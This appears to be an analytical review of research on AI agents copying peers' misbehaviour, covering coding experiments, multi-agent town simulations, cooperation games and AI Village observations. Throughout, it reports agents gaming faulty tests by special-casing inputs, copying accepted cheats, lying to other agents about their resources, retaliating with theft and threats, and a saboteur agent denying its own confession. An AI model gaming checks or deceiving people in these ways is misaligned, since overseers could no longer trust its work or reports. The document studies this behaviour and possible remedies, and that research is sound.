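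Asking coding models to check whether their own code really solved the problem reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still cheated at times. Separate reviewing models blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed grader.

### One accepted cheat shown to other models

Vaid ran most of the coding experiments described earlier on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Experiment 15 extended them to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, two other versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model worked either alone, with a record that contained a teammate's accepted cheat, or with an unlabeled record and a warning in the team chat.

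The accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model and in both open models, Llama and Qwen. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record held no accepted cheat and in 86% when it held one, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. In several earlier experiments, Vaid planted cheats taken from the work of a GPT-5.6 Luna agent. If the cheat in Experiment 15 had the same origin, the results for Llama and Qwen are further evidence of copying across families. However, these two models worked under simpler conditions, giving a single reply with the files already in the prompt and no tools for running the tests.

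Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its 84 cases with the accepted cheat in view, and it reported the faulty test every time. If the cases were independent, this result would have less than a 5% chance of occurring for any true cheating rate above about 3.5%. The bound should be somewhat looser because Vaid's experiments typically repeated 14 problems six times each. The reports are stronger evidence of resistance than the absence of cheating alone, because a model that failed to write a working cheat would also have scored zero.

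Another model's behavior can also influence a model to do harmful things other than cheat on code. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), four models committed harmful acts in 0–5% of normal tasks but in 40–95% of cases where they continued another model's unsafe history.

### Why the two studies rank the families differently

The two studies seem to rank Claude and GPT models in opposite order. No model was a target in both, however, so they do not contradict each other about any particular model. They also tested the models under very different conditions:

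| Condition | Hu and colleagues | Vaid |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
| Main OpenAI models | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, three versions of GPT-5.6 |
| Rule against cheating | None | In every agent's instructions |
| Permitted way to report a fault | None | Yes |
| Passing honestly | Possible but hard | Impossible |
| Examples of cheating | From other problems | From the same problem |

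Changes between model versions could explain much of the difference among the Claude models. Confirmed cheats fell from 85% for Opus 4.7 to 17% for Opus 5 in the same test, so a further fall by Opus 5.5 would not be surprising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, which came between them, rates it better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and much less likely to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit. Both are general assessments that don't isolate the effect of a cheating peer. Progress is also uneven, since Sonnet 4.6 copied much less than the later Opus 4.7.

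Steady progress from one release to the next does not explain the results for OpenAI. Vaid found that models from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 generations copied, and GPT-5.5 came between them.

The lack of a clear rule in the experiments by Hu and colleagues probably affected the results too. Vaid took the coding problems from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark that changes tests so that they contradict the task. On one set of these problems, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time when told little more than to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to write code just to pass. With those instructions, cheating fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.7 on impossible coding tasks, cheating fell from 45% to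 12.5% when the instructions discouraged it. A clear rule might therefore have lowered the 85% rate that Hu and colleagues found for Opus 4.7.

A rule makes the OpenAI results harder to explain, though. GPT-5.5 rarely copied without a rule, whereas other GPT models copied often despite one.

The option to report a fault raises a similar difficulty. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and request human help on a harder set of multi-file problems, cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Judging by these older models, Vaid's reporting option should have reduced cheating more in the GPT models than in Claude. Opus 5.5 always took this honest alternative to cheating, but the option can't explain why so many GPT agents ignored it.

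The form of the cheat is a better candidate explanation, because it could affect the two families in opposite ways. On one version of the harder problems, Zhong and colleagues found that more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models changed the tests. OpenAI models used a wider range of methods, and on another version they mostly wrote code tailored to particular tests. Vaid's example cheats also tailored code to particular tests, whereas the Qwen source's cheats interfered with the testing process. Each family may therefore have copied more when the example resembled the cheats it already tended to use. But the evidence on these preferences comes from 2025 models working alone, and a model may copy a method that it would not have thought of.

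A model's ability affects how much it cheats in two ways. It has to be able to recognize and carry out a cheat, which probably limited several of the smaller targets. A strong model can also solve more problems honestly, so it has less need to cheat. Hu and colleagues never counted a correct solution as a confirmed cheat, even if it contained one of the tricks.

GPT-5.5's low rate seems to be partly because it had little need to cheat. In another test, Hu and colleagues looked only at problems where the target's first attempt had failed, and let it revise its code for up to eight rounds with the grader's error report in view. After ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 cheated on 25% of these problems, compared with 0.4% of submissions in the original test. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 4% to 19%, and Opus 5 from 17% to 44%. The error report ended with a request to revise the code so that the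 tests passed, so the targets faced pressure as well as need. Vaid's agents always faced this kind of need.

Models that are capable of cheating still differ in their willingness to do it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models, each on its own, on tasks that offered shortcuts. The rate at which they exploited a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with the kind of training that followed their initial training on text. Opus 5.5's behavior in Vaid's test is also hard to attribute to inability, because it had a working cheat available and understood the problem well enough to report the faulty test.

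The most likely explanation therefore differs between the companies. Newer training and a clear rule may both have helped Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.5 may have copied little because it often had no need to cheat. Neither study separates these causes. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of cheat, on solvable and impossible problems, and add or remove the rule and the reporting option one at a time. Until someone runs that test, a low rate of copying in one of these studies is evidence about one model under specific instructions, and a weak basis for trusting everything its developer releases.

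## What happens when several companies' models share one simulated world

The coding experiments covered one kind of misconduct on short tasks. Agents that share an environment for weeks can also form alliances, bear grudges and settle into habits. Emergence AI designed its simulated town, Emergence World, to study behavior over these longer periods. The largest change in the experiment was a drop in rule-breaking by Grok agents. The best-known result is that Claude agents turned to crime after living among other companies' models, but the detailed counts support a much weaker claim.

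### Five towns with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town, each with ten agents, for up to 15 days. Four copies used one model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini). The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Every town had the same rules and the same ten roles, such as risk researcher and conflict mediator. The agents also had the same catalog of more than 120 tools, which let them walk around, talk, publish blog posts and vote on new laws.

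Each agent's energy fell steadily, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by impressing their peers, receive as gifts or steal. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the researchers supplied a tool for each to create moral dilemmas. The prompts were also ambiguous about violence. They listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, which agents had to maintain, but then described physical violence as criminal. The results therefore show how the models behave under temptation and scarcity, which may differ from how they behave in ordinary work.

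| World | Survivors | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime rose throughout |
| Grok | 0 of 10 | 183 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | Agents neglected their energy and died within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 or 352 | Crime rose quickly, then leveled off |

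The counts for the four uniform worlds come from the company's blog post, where Akkil and colleagues put the mixed world's total at 352. In their paper they give 237, without explaining the difference. They also attribute 28 arsons to one agent, Flora, in one part of the paper and 56 in another, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. The researchers ran each world several times and describe the overall pattern as consistent, but they report figures from only one representative run of each.

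### How each model behaved in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues calculated the share of each model's actions that were violations, both in its uniform world and in the mixed one:

| Model | Uniform world | Mixed world | Violations in mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 |

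Akkil and colleagues interpret these differences as normative drift in both directions, but only Grok's rate changed much. GPT-5-mini committed so few violations in either world that the difference between its two rates means little. The small fall in Gemini's rate is also hard to interpret, because the three Gemini agents in the mixed world differed from each other far more than Gemini's averages in the two worlds did. Violations made up 7.8% of Flora's actions, 3.1% of Mira's and 0.6% of Anchor's. With so few agents per model, one unusual agent can determine the model's rate.

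### Whether other models corrupted Claude

In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues wrote that Claude agents had "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when they shared a world with other companies' models, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Desmarais repeated this account for Euronews in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, writing that the Claude agents "did contribute to the crime", but didn't say how much.

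Of the two Claude agents, Kade committed the three violations described earlier and Lovely committed none. The two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's count, or 91%.

Kade's three violations also happened in a single episode. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the town library, Kade threatened Flora and then stole Flora's credits twice. The count includes the threat, but the researchers define crime as only punches, thefts and arson, so Kade committed two crimes by their definition.

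Kade's violations look like retaliation rather than copying. Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its home, and never set fire to anything. If it had picked up a general habit of breaking rules, it would probably have robbed other agents too, or robbed again at some point in its 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues also call the violations retaliatory, although they still count them as normative drift.

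The uniform Claude world can't show whether the other models led Kade to retaliate, because nobody there burned down Kade's home. A Claude agent might have retaliated in the same way against an arsonist that also ran on Claude. Researchers could test this by putting the same arsonist in both worlds. Kade's role may also have mattered, since Kade was instructed to take risks that other agents avoid.

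Otherwise, the two Claude agents kept to constructive work. Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town's behavior that built on a paper by Kade, and laid bricks for a monument to agents that had died.

Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) offers a different explanation for Claude's behavior. Akkil told the magazine that both hugs and crimes cascade, so an agent that is hugged tends to hug others within the hour. This pattern would be much better evidence of contagion than the violation rates, but the paper doesn't report measuring it. The pattern also doesn't match what Kade did, because Kade took no action against third parties.

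The company has a commercial interest in how people interpret the experiment. According to the business technology site Verdict, it builds autonomous agents and orchestration systems for enterprises. In its blog post, the company concludes that training alone can't reliably constrain agents and that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous systems. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), repeated that conclusion and the blog's crime counts. The commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts and logs so that others can check them.

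### Why the Grok agents broke fewer rules

Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbors may have restrained the Grok agents. This is possible, since most agents in the mixed world rarely broke rules. But Flora and Mira broke rules throughout much of the run, so the Grok agents also had plenty of bad examples. The researchers themselves describe the same population as a high-violation majority when they discuss Claude.

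A simpler explanation is that the Grok agents had fewer fights to join. In the all-Grok world, an agent called Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day, and Anchor immediately punched back. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations, and chains of retaliation continued until the population died out. The all-Grok world averaged about 46 crimes a day, compared with 16 to 24 in the mixed world, depending on which total is right. With only three Grok agents in the mixed world, an agent that threw a punch was less likely to meet another that would punch back. Grok's crime rate could then fall without any Grok agent adopting its neighbors' standards.

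The two rates also cover different roles. The uniform rate covers all ten, while the mixed rate covers only the three that Grok agents held there: scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist. The conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended "physical confrontations", ran on Gemini in the mixed world, so only the uniform rate includes it. Akkil and colleagues note that the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude. The model clearly matters, but that doesn't make the two averages comparable. The uniform rate also comes from only four days, so a fairer comparison would use the same roles over the first four days of both worlds.

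Akkil and colleagues suggest in their paper that crime leveled off in the mixed world because the population may have developed some restraint of its own. According to their blog post, however, crime leveled off when seven of the ten agents died.

### Deception in the world without crime

The Claude world had no crime, but it had more confirmed deception than any other. Akkil and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen all 70,489 logged actions for possible deception, then checked the flagged actions against records of credits, votes and other events. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world, 12 in the mixed world, 5 in the Gemini world, 4 in the Grok world and none in the GPT-5-mini world. Typically, an agent told its neighbors that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, although the records showed it still had some.

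The total leaves out another 11 flags in the Claude world, which concerned agents that spread false claims as part of declared experiments. Many flags were for the same lie repeated to different agents, and all 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The comparison between worlds is rough because ten Claude agents talked for the full 15 days, while the Grok agents had only four days. The checker may also have flagged Gemini agents less readily because it belongs to the same model family.

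The audit provides no evidence that sharing a world with other models made Claude more deceptive. Gemini agents committed 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed world, and Claude agents committed none. This doesn't show that the mixed world made Claude more honest either, because at the uniform world's rate, two Claude agents would have produced only about one episode.

### One trained agent among untrained ones

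A developer could also try to spread good habits deliberately. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent trained to cooperate, which they call a seed, could change the untrained agents around it. They call this effect Alignment Propagation.

In the main experiment, two teams of five agents play ten rounds of the Red-Black Game. Each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate or defect. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds multiply the points by three, five and ten, which makes betrayal more tempting.

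To create the seed, Hsing and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games. They kept the examples in which it cooperated and defended cooperation on principle, then trained the small open model Qwen3-14B on them. Teams of five ordinary Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. When a seed replaced one of the ordinary agents, teams cooperated in 62.2% of rounds.

Part of this rise comes from the seed's own vote. Suppose that the agents vote independently. For a team to cooperate in 25% of rounds, each agent must vote to cooperate about 36% of the time. If one agent then always votes to cooperate, the team needs only two of the other four votes, and it gets them about 45% of the time. The seed would have raised cooperation from 25% to 45% without persuading anyone. Real votes were not independent, because the agents heard each other first, but the calculation gives a rough benchmark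 for all of the mixed teams:

| Four untrained agents | Seed | No seed | Expected from seed's vote alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Cooperative | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Cooperative | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Cooperative | 41% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Defecting | 62% | 42% | 13% |

The cooperative seed in the LLaMA and Mistral rows is the trained Qwen agent, so these rows test influence between model families. The seed seems to have persuaded some LLaMA agents. Its effect on the Mistral agents is close to what its vote alone would produce, and the results varied a lot between runs. Results with three or more seeds are weak evidence about persuasion, since three seeds are already a majority.

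The most worrying result is in the last row, where Hsing and colleagues trained another seed to argue for defection. Cooperation fell much further than one hostile vote would explain, so the method used to spread cooperation can spread defection at least as well.

Hsing and colleagues also tested persuasion by limiting the seed to stating its vote. Qwen teams with one such muted seed cooperated in 38% of rounds, compared with 62% when the seed could argue, which suggests that the arguments mattered. However, muted teams with three or four seeds cooperated only 50% of the time, even though seeds that always voted to cooperate would have won every vote. Unless the 50% figure includes the opposing team, muting probably changed how the seeds voted.

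Larger teams provide better evidence because one vote counts for less. In teams of 10 and 15, cooperation rose from 40–60% to at least 98% when a fifth of the agents were seeds. Some of the effect also lasted when Hsing and colleagues replaced the single seed in teams that had reached stable cooperation. The rate fell from 93% to 64%, still well above 25%. However, the agents could still see the previous round's results, so the record of past cooperation may have kept the rate up.

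Training the seed may not be essential. Zheng, Hsing and colleagues reported in an earlier summary of *Alignment Propagation* that seeds outperformed a prompted Gemini 3 Pro. In the full paper, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the seed when prompted to promote cooperation.

In the second game, Sugarscape, a hundred agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one faster than the other, so they have to trade in pairs, and either partner can break a deal. Trades succeeded 91.5% of the time in a population of trained agents and 21.6% of the time in a population of untrained ones. This shows that the training carries over to a new game, but it doesn't show that cooperation spreads, because every agent in the first population had been trained.

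Hsing and colleagues tested whether trained agents' behavior spreads by placing them among neutral, untrained ones. Trades between two untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present, 34.5% when trained agents made up a fifth of the population, 30.2% at two fifths and 38.2% at half. Late in the game, the success rate was 18% with no trained agents and 55% with half, but many agents had starved by then, so the survivors may have been the better traders. So in pairwise dealings, the untrained agents mostly benefited from meeting trained ones without treating each other any better.

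### Social dilemmas with several companies' models

A group's results can change greatly even when its members don't influence each other's habits. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026), six agents contributed to a shared pool over ten rounds. Each agent started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the pool missed its target of 120, all of them risked losing what they had kept. Splitting the target equally required 2 units from each agent in every round.

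Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents followed the equal split almost perfectly and never missed the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. The Gemini agents didn't copy it, but they had contributed no surplus to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could absorb the same shortfall.

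Generosity didn't spread either. Grok 4.20 contributed far more than its share, and most other models responded by contributing less. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units on average when placed with five Grok agents, about half of an equal share. Claude Haiku and Gemini also fell below an equal share because they stopped contributing once the pool was full.

Hsing and colleagues got a different result in another game of shared contributions, where the average contribution by untrained agents rose from 58.5 to 73.4 as the number of cooperative seeds went from zero to four. A likely reason is that the seeds had been trained to argue for cooperation, whereas the agents in Huynh and colleagues' experiment saw only how much the others had paid. An agent that sees a generous partner can save money by paying less itself, and it may need an argument to do otherwise.

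Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that playing a game repeatedly can sustain cooperation, but that this benefit "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compared strategies from Claude, Gemini and GPT models in much larger groups, and found that a model could rank highly on standard benchmarks and still produce strategies that undermined cooperation. Strategies spread in that simulation because users copied successful setups, so the agents did not have to influence each other.

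A hostile player can also shift how a model describes itself. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave models personality questionnaires before and after three-player games. A neutral Llama player's agreement with Machiavellian statements rose by 6 percentage points when the other two players had the same neutral instructions, and by 36 points when one had malicious instructions and the other benevolent ones. DeepSeek showed a smaller difference, while Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss showed almost none. The players in each game differed in their instructions, not in which company's model they used, and answers to a questionnaire may not predict actions.

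Chang and colleagues found that repeating the original instructions during play often made the drift worse, possibly because those instructions told the model it was a competitive game player. A better method was to add reminders of the prosocial statements the model had endorsed before the game. This limited the rise in Llama's Machiavellian answers to 4 points.

### Observations from the AI Village

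The AI Village is less artificial than these games, but it offers weaker evidence about causes. AI Digest, a nonprofit that tracks AI capabilities, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a shared group chat and open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Its co-founder Adam Binksmith told Shaastra that the researchers observe the agents much as an anthropologist would, without a controlled experiment.

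For *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer. When one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others tend to do the same. This could be contagion, but the agents also share a schedule and a goal, so they might have stopped at about the same time anyway.

Models from different companies can build on each other's excesses. When the agents discussed what to ask human helpers to do, Claude Opus 4 proposed a worldwide artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 turned this into a scavenger hunt. The agents praised each other's ideas and kept adding to them, while OpenAI's o3 designed flowcharts and data systems. Within five minutes, the plan was too elaborate to carry out. Each addition responded to what another model had written, although an enthusiastic human partner might have drawn out the same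 behavior.

A confident statement can also make agents doubt good evidence. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped record, but other agents began to doubt it, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information. The three agents Kozobarich names in this incident all ran on Claude models, so the incident isn't evidence of influence between different companies' models.

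False claims lasted longest when agents saved them to memory. During a project to reduce poverty, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and Heifer sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as a sign of interest and decided to mention it in all future outreach. By the end of the project, they were claiming that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

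## Why a model copies a peer that breaks a rule

An agent may copy a teammate's cheating for any of three reasons. If the system approved the teammate's work, the agent may take this as permission. It may also learn how to cheat from the teammate's code, or follow the example because a peer set it. An operator can address the first cause by fixing the check that approves bad work, the second by deleting the cheat from shared files, and the third by changing which agents work together. A remedy for the wrong cause may have little effect.

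### A task with one faulty test

Most of the evidence comes from Vaid's coding experiments, where agents worked on problems with one faulty test. The instructions ended with a rule against bypassing the tests or special-casing their inputs (writing code that recognizes an input and returns whatever the test expects). An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or write "ABORT" and report the fault.

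The shared file of teammates' submissions labeled code only by whether it passed the visible tests, so it marked honest work as rejected and cheating as accepted. 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 4% after seeing only honest work, and 94% after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. But an accepted cheat shows an agent a method, a peer using it, and approval of the result, so these rates can't show which of the three led agents to copy.

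Vaid counted cheats by using a program to flag suspicious submissions and language models to review every flagged one, without access to what the agent had seen. The models rejected 22% of the flags in the first experiment, but less than 1% in the next six, after the program was revised. Zhong and colleagues found that similar monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on problems from the same benchmark, so Vaid's counts may be slightly low. But the models had little basis for favoring one experimental condition over another.

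The experiments also tested only one kind of task, and their only author, Vaid, holds equity in a startup that builds multi-agent simulations of companies. Experiments 1 to 14 used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which supplied about 80% of the 20,111 agents. However, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis of each experiment before running it.

### How much each element adds

Comparing results across the experiments gives a rough idea of what each element contributes:

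| What the agent saw | Method | Approval | Peer | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty team file | No | No | No | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Sentence on how the system accepts work | No | Yes | No | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Teammate's cheat, mostly rejected by a reviewer | Yes | Almost never | Yes | 59 of 172 (34%) |
| Teammate's cheat, unlabeled | Yes | No | Yes | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Agent's own earlier cheat, accepted | Yes | Yes | No | 72 of 84 (86%) |
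| Teammate's cheat, accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes | 84 of 84 (100%) |

The experiments used somewhat different problems and instructions, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences suggest that approval and a visible cheat each increase cheating, and that both together increase it most.

### Permission

Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted led many of them to cheat even when they worked alone. These agents had seen no cheating, so they couldn't have been copying anyone. However, the rule against special-casing still applied. The statement may have given agents a target without making them treat cheating as allowed.

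The effect of withdrawing approval is easier to interpret. In Experiment 9, agents saw an accepted cheat. Some also saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. This line cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents that had read only the sentence about acceptance cheated 44% of the time. If that is the right baseline, the line removed a little over half of the cheating that the accepted cheat had added. Because the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, some of this effect may be due to the penalty.

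Vaid also used a probe to look for signs of permission inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A probe scores new text using the difference between a model's average internal activity on two sets of examples. The probe registered the team file partly as permission. This is weak support, because a probe can detect that a model represents something without showing that it affects the model's behavior, and because the main experiments didn't use Llama.

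Explicit permission from a manager can override a rule almost completely. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing chatbot and choose among five vendors of printer toner. Two vendors had an environmental certificate and charged at least $5,200. The other three charged $3,100 or less, delivered faster and had better reviews. A note from the legal department described a state regulation that favored certified vendors.

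The models chose a certified vendor 98% of the time on average when the note stated that the regulation "requires" one, and 70% of the time when it only reported that the regulation existed. Okamoto and colleagues then kept the softer wording and added a message in which the purchasing director authorized any vendor and promised to deal with questions. Compliance fell to 17%, and one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, went from 100% to zero. The models had seldom overlooked the rule, since 96% of the replies that broke it across all the experiments also mentioned it.

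A manager's authorization is much more direct than a label in a file, and the regulation in that case was softly worded. Vaid's agents had a firm rule and could only infer that someone had waived it. Still, both sets of results suggest the same weakness, that a model can know a rule and treat something else in its context as a reason to set it aside.

This explanation suggests changing how systems approve work. Vaid recommends labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat tailored to the visible ones never gains approval. Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests from the agents. Successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary problems.

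### Method

A cheat can spread even when the system has rejected it. In Experiment 3, nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", and most also copied the same code labeled "rejected". One reason may be that agents could run the visible tests themselves and see the copied code pass, whatever its label.

In Experiment 12, a reviewer replaced the automatic label. The reviewer was another GPT-5.6 Luna agent that read and judged each submission. It approved only one cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheats and the reviewer's verdicts also cheated. Approval could account for at most one of these cases. The reviewer probably reduced cheating, because 34% is about half the rate among agents that saw an unlabeled cheat, but it is still far above the 7% for agents working alone.

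An agent that sees a teammate's rejected cheat learns a method and also sees that a teammate was willing to break the rule, and either could explain why it copies the cheat. In Experiment 1, agents saw an anonymous snippet of cheating code instead of a teammate's cheat, and cheating rose only modestly. This is weak evidence that a method alone has little effect, because Vaid ran the experiment before any team had produced a real cheat to use as an example. The snippet was therefore probably handmade, and agents copied handmade cheats much less readily than real ones. The form of the cheat also mattered in tests by Hu and colleagues, where some models that almost never copied a bare exit command did copy a cheat that resembled ordinary testing code.

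GPT-5.6 Luna also didn't need to be shown how to special-case a test. The 30 agents that cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance worked out the method themselves. Seeing a cheat may influence this model mainly by bringing the option to mind or by saving effort. Access to ready-made code can't fully explain the cheating, because agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a later problem, where the old code was useless.

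Deleting rejected cheats from shared files would remove the method and the peer's example together. Vaid lists this as a test for future research.

### The social source

A peer's example seems to increase cheating less than approval or a working cheat does. In Experiment 4, agents saw the same kind of accepted cheat presented either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 repeated it when it was presented as their own, so most of the copying didn't require a peer.

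The gap of 12 agents may understate the social effect. Copying of teammates was already at its maximum, so the experiment couldn't have detected a stronger effect. Agents may also have repeated their own supposed cheat to be consistent, which would raise the number that cheated in the condition without a peer. Fewer agents copy an unlabeled cheat, so a comparison using one would leave more room to see a difference.

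Models sometimes copy peers even when copying achieves nothing. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of how language models learn the norms of a community, compares models with children. Children imitate unnecessary actions because they infer that the actions are norms, and they do so less when imitation has a downside or the action has another explanation. The models didn't respond to these cues as children do. Their copying correlated with their general ability to follow norms, and it continued even when it was explicitly penalized. Copying an unnecessary action is better evidence of social influence than copying a cheat, because an unnecessary action offers no useful shortcut. However, the study doesn't show that models would copy a prohibited action as readily as an unnecessary one.

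If models simply imitated whatever a peer did, news of a violation would always lead to more violations. Okamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a line to the purchase request about the company's Austin office. The peer was thus another office, described in a sentence or two, and not an AI agent whose work the model could inspect. The table gives the average share of recommendations that followed the regulation, with the softer wording of the rule:

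| News about the Austin office | No fine mentioned | Small fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 45% |
| Chose an uncertified vendor and received a fine | 92% | 80% |
| Chose an uncertified vendor and escaped an audit | 52% | 30% |
| Chose a certified vendor and passed an audit | 91% | 71% |

The Austin office did the same thing in the second and third rows, but the news about it had opposite effects. The models were responding to what happened to the office at least as much as to its example. News that the office had escaped punishment had a statistically clear effect on only two of the twelve models, whereas news that it had been fined had a large effect on several. When a small fine was mentioned, news that the office had been fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.

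Cost alone probably doesn't explain the effect of the fine. The cheapest certified vendor charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, and the Austin office had paid a fine of $4,800. A chatbot that considered only cost would recommend the certified vendor only if it put the chance of such a fine at 50% or more. One office's fine is weak evidence that the chance is that high, so news of the fine may also have made the regulation seem more serious.

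The right-hand column shows that a small fine that is unlikely to be imposed can weaken a rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centers, where parents collected their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, because they treated it as the price of being late. A penalty written into a rule can therefore make a model more likely to break it, while seeing a peer penalized can make the model less likely to do so, which fits the large effect of the audit line in Experiment 9.

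### Excuses that spread with the cheating

A peer can give a model a reason to cheat as well as an example of cheating. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) placed 1,260 agents in 420 teams. Each team had three agents running the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Every agent had its own coding task with one faulty test. One task asked for a function that identifies leap years, but a test wrongly expected 1900 to be one.

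After the three agents had run their tests, the scripted member did one of three things, chosen at random for each team. In some teams it announced that it had written the expected value into its code and that everyone did this with broken tests. In others it reported that it had followed the specification, left the test failing and explained why. In the rest it stayed silent. The agents had different tasks, so they had no code to copy from each other.

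| Model | Silent peer | Cheating peer | Honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 90% | 73% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cheating peer raised the overall rate only from 63% to 66%, and DeepSeek accounts for nearly all of the increase. Across the other six models, the rate was 60% with a silent peer and 61% with a cheating one.

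The high cheating rates with a silent peer probably reflect the instructions. Each agent read that it had already failed three times and that the system would accept a task once all its tests passed. The instructions prohibited changes to the test file but not special-casing, so some of the acts that Ozer and colleagues counted as cheating violated the specification but no explicit ban. Agents that already had a target, and no clear rule against reaching it by special-casing, needed a peer's permission less.

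The peer's excuse spread more widely than its behavior. Among agents that cheated, 14% described cheating as normal when the peer admitted cheating, compared with 3% when it stayed silent. For DeepSeek, the figures were 36% and 2%. Agents usually described cheating as their own team's custom, although the peer had said that everyone did it. One DeepSeek agent told its user that it was following "the team's established practice", and a Kimi agent concluded that the peer's message "validates the approach".

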